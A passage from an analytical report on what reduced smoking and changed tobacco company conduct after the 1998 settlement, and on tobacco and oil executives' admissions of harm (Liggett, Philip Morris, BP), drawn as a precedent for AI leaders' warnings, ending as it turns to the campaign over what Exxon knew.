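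In January 1998 a new set of chief executives appeared before the House and conceded that nicotine was addictive under current definitions of the word. Before the hearing they had asked the committee's chairman, Tom Bliley, not to swear them in as a group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Execs Get Cool Reception at House Hearing*. They did not want another photograph of tobacco chiefs with their right hands raised. Bliley represented a tobacco district in Virginia and had been the industry's main defender on Waxman's subcommittee in 1994.

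## What changed smoking and company conduct after the 1998 settlement

The Master Settlement Agreement probably reduced smoking mainly by making cigarettes more expensive, although none of its terms set a price. To cover their payments to the states, the companies raised the price by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, the month they signed. Cigarette prices rose by roughly 30 percent over 1998.

Fortune (2026) attributes the long decline in American smoking to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and growing disapproval of smoking in public. The campaign against the tobacco companies could have helped with any of these. But the causes overlapped in time, and researchers have measured the effect of price far more reliably than the effect of exposing the companies' conduct.

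### Price, taxes and smoking bans

Studies in high-income countries have found that tobacco sales fall by 0.25 to 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, according to *Modelling the impact of raising tobacco taxes on public health and finance*.

Suppose a shop sells 100 packs a week at $2 each, and the price rises by 30 percent to $2.60. With an elasticity of 0.3, sales fall by 0.3 × 30 = 9 percent, to 91 packs. Across the usual range of elasticities, sales would fall by 7.5 to 15 percent, which is a lot for a single price rise. At 91 packs, the shop's customers spend about $237 a week instead of $200. Because sales fell by a smaller percentage than the price rose, the companies could pay the states out of the extra revenue.

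Smokers' responses to price vary considerably with age and income. *Projecting the impact of strengthened tobacco control policy on disparities* simulates a tax rise of $1.50 a pack, using a price elasticity of about 0.52 for young people on low incomes and 0.20 for better-off young people. For adults over 24, the values are about 0.30 and 0.12. The simulation also assumes that a price rise makes adults quit only in the year it happens but deters teenagers for years, as each new group reaches the age at which people start smoking. Under these assumptions, much of the benefit comes slowly. Poor smokers are the most likely to quit, but those who keep smoking lose the largest share of their income to the tax.

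Taxes eventually raised cigarette prices by more than the settlement did, at least in Minnesota, where a pack went up by 76 cents in 1999, the year after the state settled. *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* reports that federal taxes later rose by 77 cents a pack and state taxes by $3.10, together about five times as much. This study is also a simulation that takes its elasticities from earlier research, so it isn't independent evidence that higher prices reduce smoking, but the tax increases are a matter of record. The ratio would be lower in tobacco-growing states such as Virginia, which taxed cigarettes lightly.

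Unlike taxes, which raise the price of every cigarette, bans on smoking in offices and restaurants remove occasions to smoke and protect people nearby. Researchers generally find that employees smoke less after a workplace ban takes effect. The effect is harder to measure than that of taxes, because the states with strict bans were often raising taxes and funding anti-smoking campaigns at the same time. The settlement did little directly to bring about the bans, because it left out the workplace ban in the failed 1997 deal and states and cities had to pass their own laws.

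### Advertising that attacked the companies

Florida settled with the tobacco companies in 1997 and started a $25 million advertising campaign called "truth" in 1998. Its television advertisements showed young people confronting the industry. To appeal to teenagers who dislike being told what to do, the campaign tried to persuade them that cigarette makers were the ones manipulating them.

After a year, smoking had dropped from 18.5 to 15 percent among Florida's middle-school students and from 27.4 to 25.2 percent among its high-school students, according to Slater in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, relative declines of about 19 and 8 percent. Given the elasticities above, the 1998 price rise could plausibly explain most of the high-school decline, but it is unlikely to explain the middle-school decline unless younger children are unusually sensitive to price.

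Comparisons with other states are more helpful, since the companies raised their prices everywhere. In the campaign's first year, attitudes to tobacco changed sharply among Florida's teenagers but hardly at all among teenagers nationally. Young Floridians had smoked at rates comparable to those of their peers in states without similar programmes, but by 2001–02 they smoked less. Florida then ended the campaign. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, found that smoking was still falling in 2004 but by 2006 had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. This pattern fits a campaign that worked while it lasted, although one state's experience can't rule out other causes.

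The American Legacy Foundation, which the settlement created, took the "truth" campaign national in February 2000. In its best-known commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from smoking.

The main evidence that the national campaign worked comes from Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*. They used the fact that teenagers saw many more of the advertisements in some cities than in others, because the foundation placed them on cable channels and the share of homes with cable varied widely among the country's 210 television markets. They measured exposure in gross rating points, the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the number of times it sees the advertisement. A commercial that reaches half of a city's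 teenagers four times each scores 200.

They then matched each market's score with a survey of about 50,000 students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades, taken every spring from 1997 to 2002. Students in heavily exposed markets were less likely to have smoked in the past month, even after the researchers adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, parents' education and local incomes. The link was weak in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, and clear by 2001, as one would expect if the advertisements were responsible.

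Smoking among these students fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that without the "truth" campaign it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent, so they credited the campaign with about 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, or 22 percent of the decline. CrimeSolutions, a federal site that rates prevention programmes, converts this into roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. That is a substantial benefit from advertising, but by their estimate more than three-quarters of the decline had other causes.

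Exposure to the advertisements wasn't randomized across cities, so heavily exposed cities may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The students counted as wholly unexposed were those surveyed before 2000, and much besides the campaign changed after that. Slater also points to the evaluators' close relationship with the campaign. One of them, Cheryl Healton, ran the foundation that paid for it. These problems don't show that the estimate is wrong, but I would treat 22 percent as a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

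The same group later studied who took up smoking. *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) used annual interviews with 8,904 people who had been 12 to 17 in 1997. Each additional 10,000 rating points of exposure was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. The group estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 people from becoming smokers by 2004. Following the same people over time strengthens the study, but it again measured exposure by market, so it shares the main weakness of the first.

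Researchers have found less evidence of lasting effects. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* uses data from 2002 to 2017 and finds no evidence that students with more exposure to the advertisements in twelfth grade were less likely to start smoking by age 19 or 20. One possible reason is that people who haven't smoked by twelfth grade are already unlikely to start. Teenagers were also moving from television to social media during those years.

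It is also unclear whether the advertisements worked because they attacked the industry. Pechmann and Reibling (2006), in *Antismoking advertisements for youths*, showed Californian ninth-graders eight types of anti-smoking advertisement. True stories about people harmed by smoking reduced intentions to smoke by 35 percent, while advertisements that criticised the industry had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspected that Californian teenagers had grown tired of such advertisements after seeing them for years. An experiment of this kind also doesn't capture what happens when teenagers discuss the advertisements with each other.

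*Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke et al., 2017) linked a later FDA campaign to fewer teenagers starting to smoke. That campaign focused on what smoking does to the smoker, so an anti-smoking campaign can apparently succeed without portraying tobacco companies as villains.

The companies' own efforts did worse. Philip Morris had run its "Think. Don't Smoke" youth campaign since 1998. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) found that teenagers who remembered the "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the Philip Morris campaign were more likely to intend to smoke soon, though no more likely to start. Teenagers who already dislike smoking may remember anti-smoking advertisements better, but that wouldn't explain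 why the two campaigns had opposite associations with the wish to smoke.

### Whether naming executives helped

None of these studies isolates the effect of naming executives, because they compared whole campaigns or broad types of advertisement. Isolating it would require showing comparable audiences the same message with and without a named person. The "truth" campaign combined facts about disease, old company memos, a youth brand and mockery of the industry, so even a perfect estimate of its effect would not show which of these mattered.

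The settlement also barred the foundation from spending its advertising fund on messages that vilified or personally attacked anyone, including people identified only by their employer. Lorillard sued in 2002, claiming the foundation had broken this clause. The Delaware Supreme Court described one commercial in which three young people drive around "tobacco suburbia" at night looking for executives, admire the size of their houses, and play them a hypnosis tape about finding a new job. In another, they try to deliver a lie detector to a company's vice president of marketing. The foundation had blurred the faces of the company's staff.

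The court ruled for the foundation in 2006. According to the opinion on Leagle, it found that the commercials did refer to tobacco employees, one apparently by her first name, but were too good-humoured and accurate to be personal attacks. The foundation had gone further on its website, where visitors could fill in the blanks of an angry letter and email it to real tobacco employees. A lower court held that these emails were personal attacks but considered the breach too minor to deserve a remedy. By then Lorillard had blocked the emails with a filter that cost less than $1,000.

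California's 1994 television advertisement, which showed footage of the seven chief executives, was much closer to a campaign against named people. But it can't explain the state's most impressive results, which came before it. Adult smoking in California fell from 22.7 to 18 percent between 1989 and 1993, about twice the national rate of decline, and then levelled off. California had also been spending less on the programme, so the advertisement may have done some good that doesn't appear in the figures. Even the "truth" campaign's own website attributes the 1994 testimony to "the CEOs from 7 major tobacco companies" without naming them.

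There is better evidence that attacks on the industry changed what people thought of it. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* compares young adults in states with and without aggressive campaigns against the companies. Those in the campaign states had twice the odds of believing that cigarette companies deny that cigarettes are addictive. People with such beliefs tended to dislike the industry, and those who disliked it tended to be less far along towards regular smoking. This is consistent with the theory behind "truth", but smoking may also have led people to think better of the companies.

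### The racketeering judgment and the companies' profits

The federal government's 1999 civil racketeering suit went to trial in September 2004. On 17 August 2006, after nine months of trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found the companies liable for racketeering. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, her 1,682-page opinion found that for decades the companies had covered up the health risks of smoking and marketed cigarettes to children.

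The racketeering statute applies to people or companies that commit a pattern of crimes through a joint enterprise. The crimes in this case were frauds carried out by mail and broadcast. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so Kessler had to decide what people in the companies had known. She found that they had long known that smoking causes disease and nicotine is addictive, but had denied both in public.

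The companies appealed, arguing that she had pooled the knowledge of many employees instead of identifying particular people who made statements they knew to be false. The appeals court in Washington upheld her on this point in 2009 because it considered her findings sufficient to infer that senior executives had known their statements were false or had recklessly ignored the truth. It therefore did not need to decide whether a judge may pool employees' knowledge.

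This was the kind of finding about executives' state of mind that prosecutors had given up hope of getting in a perjury case. It was easier to obtain here because the standard of proof was lower and the judge could draw on fifty years of statements instead of one morning's testimony. But the government had not sued any executives, so the judgment made none of them individually liable.

It also cost the companies none of their past profits. The government had asked for $280 billion that it said they had earned through fraud. The statute, as quoted in an opinion on Justia, lets judges "prevent and restrain" violations. In February 2005, during the trial, the appeals court ruled that this covers only future violations. The government had argued that companies are less likely to commit fraud if they expect to lose the proceeds. The court answered that taking past profits remedies past conduct,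 and that by the government's reasoning almost any penalty could count as prevention.

Kessler could therefore order the companies to change their statements and marketing, but not to give up their past profits. She prohibited further deception and terms such as "light" and "low tar". She also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, "light" and "low tar" cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and secondhand smoke.

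| Where the companies had to publish the statements | Date | Time since the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and television | From 26 November 2017 | 11 years |
| Company websites | By 18 June 2018 | Almost 12 years |
| Cigarette packs | By 21 November 2018 | 12 years |
| About 200,000 shops | From July 2023, in place until June 2025 | Almost 17 years |

The delay was due mostly to appeals. In 2009 the appeals court approved the statements in general but struck down the shop displays, because Kessler had not taken enough account of shopkeepers, who weren't parties to the case. The companies then fought over the wording, especially an introduction saying that they had deliberately deceived the public. In 2015 the appeals court agreed that the introduction was about past conduct and had to be removed. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* (2017) describes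 the agreement that put the statements into Sunday newspapers and onto the major television networks. The dispute about shops continued until December 2022. According to American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *History of the Racketeering Lawsuit Against the Tobacco Industry* (2024), the parties settled it to avoid another trial.

As a result, the published statements told Americans that smoking kills and that the companies had designed cigarettes to keep people addicted. They did not say that a court had found the companies had deceived the public for half a century. Most readers in 2017 already knew that smoking kills. The companies fought hardest to remove the language about their own dishonesty, and they largely succeeded.

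### Marketing, settlement money and the states' interest

After the 1998 settlement, the tobacco companies took down their billboards but increased their total marketing spending, from about $6.7 billion in 1998 to $8.24 billion in 1999, $9.57 billion in 2000 and more than $15 billion in 2003. The settlement did not restrict discounts, and most of the extra money went toward lowering cigarette prices in shops. In 2000 the companies spent only $694 million on conventional advertising, about 7 percent of the total.

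The discounts matter because the price increase was the most effective part of the settlement. Coupons return some of that increase to the people most sensitive to price, who are the most likely to quit or never start because of it. The discounts didn't cancel the 45-cent increase, and the companies still earned more per pack. But the discounts probably made the settlement less effective than an increase of that size would suggest.

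Tobacco-control spending in the United States peaked in 2000 at little more than $2 a person, while spending on cigarette marketing that year was $34 a person. The companies paid $250 million into the foundation's advertising fund in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reports that these required payments ended in 2003, just as researchers were gathering evidence that the campaign worked.

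The states received far more money than the foundation and could spend it as they liked. Between 2000 and 2005 they put less than 4 percent of their settlement payments into tobacco control. Much of the rest went to health care or closing budget gaps. Critics of the settlement see this as its greatest failure, and it is hard to disagree, since the states had justified their lawsuits by the cost of treating sick smokers. The attorneys general who negotiated the settlement could have insisted on a minimum for prevention, but they would have had trouble binding their legislatures, which control state budgets.

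The settlement also gave the states a reason to want steady cigarette sales, because the companies pay less when they ship fewer cigarettes. Several states sold bonds backed by future payments, so investors depended on those sales too. The signatories could also reduce their payments if they lost customers to companies that hadn't signed and sold cheaper cigarettes. To prevent that, the states passed laws making those companies put money aside for every cigarette they sold.

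The conflict of interest became apparent in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might not be able to make its next settlement payment. More than thirty state attorneys general, whose offices had been suing the company five years earlier, asked the court to lower the bond.

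The states still raised cigarette taxes repeatedly despite their new interest. As in the example of the shop, when the price rises by 30 percent and sales fall by 9 percent, there is more money to collect. Higher taxes therefore helped both public health and the budget. Legislators were much less keen on prevention campaigns, which cost money and reduced revenue.

### The 2009 law and current smoking rates

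The FDA sought authority over cigarettes in 1994 and claimed it in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that authority. Congress granted it in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed in June 2009. Philip Morris supported the bill, while its main competitors opposed it.

The Act has changed how companies sell cigarettes more than it has changed the product. Companies need the FDA's permission to introduce new tobacco products or to claim that one is safer than another. The Act also banned most flavoured cigarettes, except menthol, and prohibited labels such as "light" and "mild". The FDA can order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and it may not ban cigarettes. It proposed a limit on nicotine only in January 2025, more than thirty years after its commissioner first raised the subject.

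In 2025, 9.1 percent of American adults smoked cigarettes (margin of error 8.6 to 9.7 percent), according to preliminary figures in *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026). The rate was 9.9 percent in 2024 and 42.4 percent in 1965, according to *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026).

About 24 percent of adults smoked in 1998, so the rate has fallen by a little over half a percentage point a year since the settlement, almost exactly as fast as in the three decades before. Relative to the number of people still smoking, the decline has roughly doubled in speed, from less than 2 percent a year to about 3.5 percent. Higher prices and the campaigns after 1998 could well explain that acceleration. But adult smoking was already falling steadily while the companies were winning every case,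 and the harm has fallen because fewer people smoke, not because cigarettes have become safe.

Cigarettes have nearly disappeared among teenagers. In 2025, 1.4 percent of middle-school and high-school students had smoked one in the past 30 days, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*. The figure needs some caution because the Trump administration stopped collecting data for the survey in April 2025 (Glantz 2026, *2025 NYTS highlights problems with FDA's permissive policy toward e-cigarettes*). More students, 5.2 percent, used e-cigarettes, as did 6.7 percent of adults.

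## Tobacco and oil executives who admitted the harm, 1996–2010

Some tobacco and oil executives admitted without a court order that their products were dangerous, and went on selling them. They are a closer precedent for AI leaders who warn about their own technology than the seven tobacco executives who told Congress in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The admission that most damaged the tobacco industry came from Bennett LeBow, who controlled its smallest major company and spoke out because he feared bankruptcy. The larger tobacco companies that followed, and the oil company BP, made weaker admissions at less risk to themselves.

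### Bennett LeBow and Liggett

LeBow was chairman of Brooke Group, the parent company of Liggett. By 1996 Liggett had less than 2 percent of the American cigarette market and so little money that Philip Morris was paying part of its legal bills. Unlike Philip Morris, Liggett probably couldn't survive losing a state's lawsuit. Frontline's *1996* reports that LeBow expected a single state's victory to bankrupt the company, so in March 1996, after secret negotiations, he settled with five states and with the lawyers in a nationwide class action. The states got about $5 million over ten years and a small share of Liggett's profits.

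LeBow was also trying to take over RJR Nabisco and separate its food business from its tobacco business. The board objected mainly that a court might block the split because of the tobacco lawsuits. Under the settlement, the class-action lawyers and four of the attorneys general promised not to try to block it. A Columbia law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit* called the deal a "master stroke", but the takeover failed.

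The 1996 settlement contained no admission about cancer or addiction, and its protection soon weakened. In May a federal appeals court blocked the nationwide class action, and lawyers filed about 20 new class actions state by state. More states were also suing. LeBow needed a second deal, and this time the attorneys general wanted him to admit the harm and hand over documents.

He announced that deal with 22 states on 20 March 1997. Liggett could keep making and selling cigarettes, but it acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors. According to The New York Times (1997), it also agreed to print an addiction warning on its packs, let its employees testify against the other companies, and pay the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years.

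The states could not expect much money from their quarter share of Liggett's profits. Frontline reports that Liggett made a pretax loss of $14.6 million in 1996, which would have left the states with nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* instead gives a profit of about $8 million, which would have given the states $2 million a year to share. The admission about addiction was also less useful in court than it sounded. Richard Kluger, a historian of the industry, told the New York Times that defence lawyers could still call smoking a hard habit to break and point to the millions who had quit.

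The attorneys general wanted the documents more than the money. They included notes from the Committee of Counsel, a group of in-house lawyers who coordinated the companies' strategy. The four larger companies argued that attorney-client privilege covered the papers and that Liggett could not waive it for them. On the day the settlement was announced, they obtained a restraining order from a judge in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where Reynolds had its headquarters. But under the settlement, Liggett was to file disputed papers with every court hearing a tobacco case, so that each judge could decide what the plaintiffs could see. Courts in Florida, Illinois, Texas and Mississippi soon ordered Liggett's papers delivered to them under seal, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

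The other companies attacked LeBow's sincerity by releasing part of a 1993 deposition in which he swore he did not believe tobacco was addictive and answered "I don't know" when asked whether smoking causes lung cancer. FAMRI's *Brion Trial* records that in July 1997 he told the jury in the Florida flight attendants' case that smoking causes cancer, heart disease and emphysema. His company's legal position had changed in those four years, though the science hardly had. Henry Waxman credited LeBow for the admission but said he was acting out of self-interest and "not doing this because he's a great humanitarian".

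The admission allowed Liggett to survive. It changed what the company said and, to a lesser extent, how it marketed cigarettes, since Liggett also accepted the FDA's proposed limits on marketing to young people. It can't have done much to reduce disease, because Liggett made fewer than one in fifty cigarettes sold in the United States. The effect on the other companies is harder to judge. Their share prices fell at once, and three months later they announced a national settlement, which Congress eventually rejected. But they were facing dozens of state lawsuits by then, and several experts doubted that Liggett's papers would matter much because so many damaging documents were already public.

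### The hearing of 29 January 1998

The five chief executives who testified before the House Commerce Committee in January 1998 wanted Congress to pass that settlement. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record describes the industry's "huge payoff" as immunity from class actions and from punitive damages for past misconduct, plus a yearly cap on other damages. Kellman reports in *Tobacco Executives Clear The Air Admit Nicotine Addictive, Push For Settlement* that Nicholas Brookes of Brown & Williamson told the committee the companies could not accept a law without limits on their liability.

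The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Witness Contradicts Execs’ Testimony* (1998) quoted the executives' answers on addiction from the transcript. Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco said that "under the way people use the term today, I agree, it is". Vincent Gierer of U.S. Tobacco and Geoffrey Bible of Philip Morris both limited their answers to "some definitions". Laurence Tisch of Loews, whose son Andrew had sworn the opposite in 1994, said, "Under the definition that you are using today, I gather, it would be addictive." Brookes wouldn't use the word, though he knew that "the rest of the world does".

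The hedges made legal sense because if an executive had simply said yes, plaintiffs could have asked when his company found out. The new chiefs attributed the change to the definition, which let them avoid saying that their predecessors had been wrong. They were just as careful about disease. Goldstone and Tisch each said that smoking "plays a role" when asked whether it caused problems such as lung cancer.

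Eleven days later Walker Merryman, the Tobacco Institute's chief spokesman, told jurors in Minnesota's lawsuit that he did not believe the executives had testified that nicotine is addictive. An industry lawyer said the transcript would prove him right. In that case and nearly 40 others, the companies were still denying that nicotine is addictive. The executives' hedged answers let the companies sound candid to Congress while keeping that defence in court.

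The executives also offered to publish some 30 million pages that their companies had already given to Minnesota's lawyers. The state's attorney general replied that the most damaging pages would come out at the trial anyway. The admissions therefore did the companies little harm, but also gained them nothing from Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported that none of the 30 committee members who spoke endorsed the settlement.

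LeBow had acknowledged the dangers of smoking under oath six months before this hearing, and in plainer words. Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026) nevertheless treats the hearing as the first time tobacco executives did so.

### Philip Morris accepts the science

In October 1999, a few weeks after the federal government filed its racketeering suit, Philip Morris stated on its website that smoking "is addictive, as that term is most commonly used today". Critics complained that this only described other people's opinion, and in 2000 the company said it shared that opinion.

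*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) uses internal company papers to trace Philip Morris's decision to admit that smoking is addictive. In the 1980s the industry feared it could not defend smoking as a free choice if smokers were addicted. By 1999 Philip Morris saw more advantage in admitting addiction than in denying it, because the admission strengthened the legal defence that smokers had assumed the risk. That defence works best against people who start smoking after the warning, and much less well against those who started in the 1950s.

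Philip Morris also used the admission in the racketeering case. It argued that the court could find it liable only if it was likely to commit fraud again, and that its website made further fraud impossible. Judge Kessler rejected this defense.

The company's scientists did not fully agree with its new public position. An internal group of pharmacologists and psychologists, which first met in February 2000, concluded that the evidence that people smoke for nicotine's effects on the brain was "not compelling". The group thought habits, stress and friends also mattered, a view that Elias and colleagues consider consistent with independent research. Like a denial, a public admission of danger can serve a company's legal needs and be poor evidence of what its experts think.

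### The campaign for federal regulation

Philip Morris and other companies sued to stop the FDA from regulating cigarettes, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Soon afterward, Philip Morris began calling for Congress to give the agency that power. In *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone examined about 3,000 internal documents to find out why.

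Philip Morris first hired researchers to test, in twelve focus groups, which explanations for its support of regulation people would believe. Participants found business reasons, such as a more predictable market, more plausible than moral ones, so the company emphasised stability and predictability. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation would help the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. A company poll that month suggested he might be right. When people learned that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, the share who viewed it unfavourably dropped from 50 to 35 percent. Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

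Philip Morris did not publish all of its conditions. It insisted that Congress keep the clause on state law in the 1965 labelling Act, the basis of the tobacco companies' preemption defence, but the policy paper it put on its website in March 2001 did not mention this. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have repealed the clause, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any such bill.

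The 2009 tobacco control Act met only some of the company's terms.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What Congress enacted in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | FDA could not eliminate it | FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | FDA could not make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit |
| Pack warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Pictures and text on half of the front and back |
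| "Light" and similar labels | Allowed | Banned |
| Claims of lower risk | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
| Preemption of smokers' claims | Kept | Largely kept |

Critics of the bill thought Philip Morris had won. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* argues that the bill gave the company many, and probably most, of the measures it preferred. "Most" is too strong when measured against what the company asked for in 2001, but Philip Morris did keep the preemption clause, on which its lobbyist had refused to compromise. Cigarette companies later delayed the picture warnings, one of the terms on which Philip Morris had lost. They sued, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, and the companies were still winning postponements in December 2022, according to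 *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

Philip Morris's rivals charged that the law would protect the market leader. The law restricted the advertising and new products that a small brand needs to win smokers away from Marlboro. The charge is plausible, and it helps explain why Philip Morris supported regulation that the others opposed. But the law could reduce smoking even if it also kept Marlboro ahead.

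The health groups that supported the bill had wanted federal regulation for much longer than Philip Morris. Some had petitioned the FDA to regulate cigarettes since the late 1970s, and after the Supreme Court's ruling only Congress could give the agency that power. In 2001 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected to the company's version of regulation, a House bill that protected the taste of cigarettes. They warned that if an FDA-ordered change made even a few people stop smoking, the companies could cite that as proof that cigarettes had become unpalatable.

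Other health advocates thought the alliance was a mistake, and Philip Morris had hoped for this kind of split. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) describes the company's plan to divide public health groups and set itself apart from its competitors. The company's research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. That risk was serious, but it was probably worth taking to get an agency that could order less nicotine. The agency has been slow to use that power, so the bargain looks worse now than it did in 2009.

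### John Browne and BP

On 19 May 1997, two months after Liggett's admission, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said at Stanford University that scientists effectively agreed on a "discernible human influence on the climate". In the full text, *Climate Change Speech* (Browne, 1997), he said companies should act now, but "not because we can be certain climate change is happening". His caution was more justified than the tobacco chiefs' the following January, because climate scientists in 1997 were still uncertain how much warming people had caused, while the Surgeon General had called nicotine addictive a decade before.

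Browne promised that BP would control its own emissions, fund research, join projects to cut emissions abroad, develop alternative energy and take part in the policy debate. He said BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the total was about 95 million including the fuel its customers burned. Even if BP had eliminated all the emissions from its operations, more than 90 percent of that total would have remained.

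Browne wanted BP's solar business to reach $1 billion in sales within a decade, but he said alternative energy was "not instead of oil and gas. It is additional." He called drastic limits on carbon emissions "surely wrong". He expected world oil demand to grow from almost 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million in ten years, and told the audience this would be very profitable for efficient companies.

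Browne recalled in *A fractured future* (2013) that, after the speech, other chief executives asked whether he had lost the plot and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, accused BP of "leaving the church". Some environmental groups accused BP of greenwash. But he ran the company for another ten years, and his resignation in 2007 had nothing to do with climate policy.

BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby against limits on emissions, around this time. All Our Yesterdays' *May 19, 1997* (2022), a blog post on the anniversary, describes the speech as the end of the oil majors' united front. Shell left the coalition in 1998, and it closed in 2002. By then the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which the coalition had opposed, so BP's departure weakened the lobby but did not defeat its main aim.

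BP set a target of cutting its own emissions to 10 percent below the 1990 level by 2010, and let its business units trade emission permits with each other. Suppose a refinery would have to spend $40 to avoid a tonne of emissions, while an oilfield could do it for $5 by burning off less waste gas. The oilfield makes the cut and sells its spare permit to the refinery, and BP saves $35. The company met its target eight years early, and Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases* praised it for doing so. BP had really changed how it operated, but meeting the target so early suggests that the target was easy. Browne had already told his Stanford audience that BP had cut gas flaring in Norway by more than 80 percent, mainly through simple, cheap measures.

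In 2000 BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". It had merged with Amoco in 1998 and bought another American oil company, ARCO, in 2000. By 2005 it was producing about 4 million barrels of oil and gas a day, more than twice as much as in 1997. Much of the increase came from fields that other companies had already developed, so it did not add the same amount to the world's emissions, but it shows that BP was investing in oil and gas. In 2005 BP announced that it would spend $8 billion on alternative energy over ten years, or $800 million a year, when its total capital spending was about $14 billion a year.

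### Costly and cheap admissions

By the time Philip Morris and BP accepted the science, their critics didn't need them to confirm it. LeBow, however, gave plaintiffs new access to the tobacco companies' private discussions and to insiders who could explain them.

It's also much safer for a company to admit a danger than to admit misconduct. Philip Morris volunteered that smoking is addictive but fought for years to avoid saying that it had deceived the public. Adults may legally buy cigarettes even though they are addictive, but an admission of deception could support a claim for fraud, which *Cipollone* had left open to smokers. LeBow did concede misconduct when he said the industry had marketed to minors, but in exchange the states released Liggett from their claims.

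That exchange mostly hurt his competitors, who had 98 percent of the market and far more money for plaintiffs to pursue. Philip Morris would have given up much more in the same bargain, because a quarter of its profits would have been an enormous sum and its papers would have exposed mainly itself. Liggett took a greater risk of its own in April 1998, when it agreed to help the Justice Department's criminal investigation of the industry. The company had asked for immunity from prosecution, but the department refused.

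## The campaign over what Exxon knew, 2012–2024

In June 2012 about two dozen scientists, lawyers, historians and public-opinion researchers met for two days in La Jolla, California, to discuss whether the methods that had worked against tobacco companies would work against oil companies. They suspected that oil companies had long known about climate change, but they lacked the documents to prove it. Over the next twelve years journalists found such documents about Exxon, Congress questioned its chief executive under oath, and shareholders replaced a quarter of its board in 2021. Exxon produced more oil and gas in 2024 than in 2021.

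### The La Jolla workshop

*Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (Shulman, 2012) summarised the meeting. Its organisers included the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute, and staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They invited several veterans of the tobacco cases: Stanton Glantz, who had received the box of Brown & Williamson papers in 1994; Roberta Walburn, a lawyer in Minnesota's lawsuit; and Sharon Eubanks, a lawyer in the federal racketeering case.

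Walburn said internal documents had let her team tell the judge and jury to look at the companies' own words instead of choosing between rival experts. The participants thought similar papers might exist at oil companies and their trade associations. They discussed getting them through discovery or congressional subpoenas, and thought a single sympathetic state attorney general might also do a great deal to obtain them. Glantz warned that the most valuable papers would probably stay secret unless lawyers made publication a goal in its own right.

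Heede was working on another tool, a tally of the emissions from the fuel each large producer had sold since 1864, so that campaigners could attribute part of the damage to a particular company. Oreskes suggested calculating Exxon's contribution to sea-level rise in Key West or Venice. Myles Allen, a climate scientist, agreed in principle but said the calculation was easy to get wrong. One objection was that many Americans might think it unfair to blame a company for emissions from before it knew that carbon dioxide was harmful.

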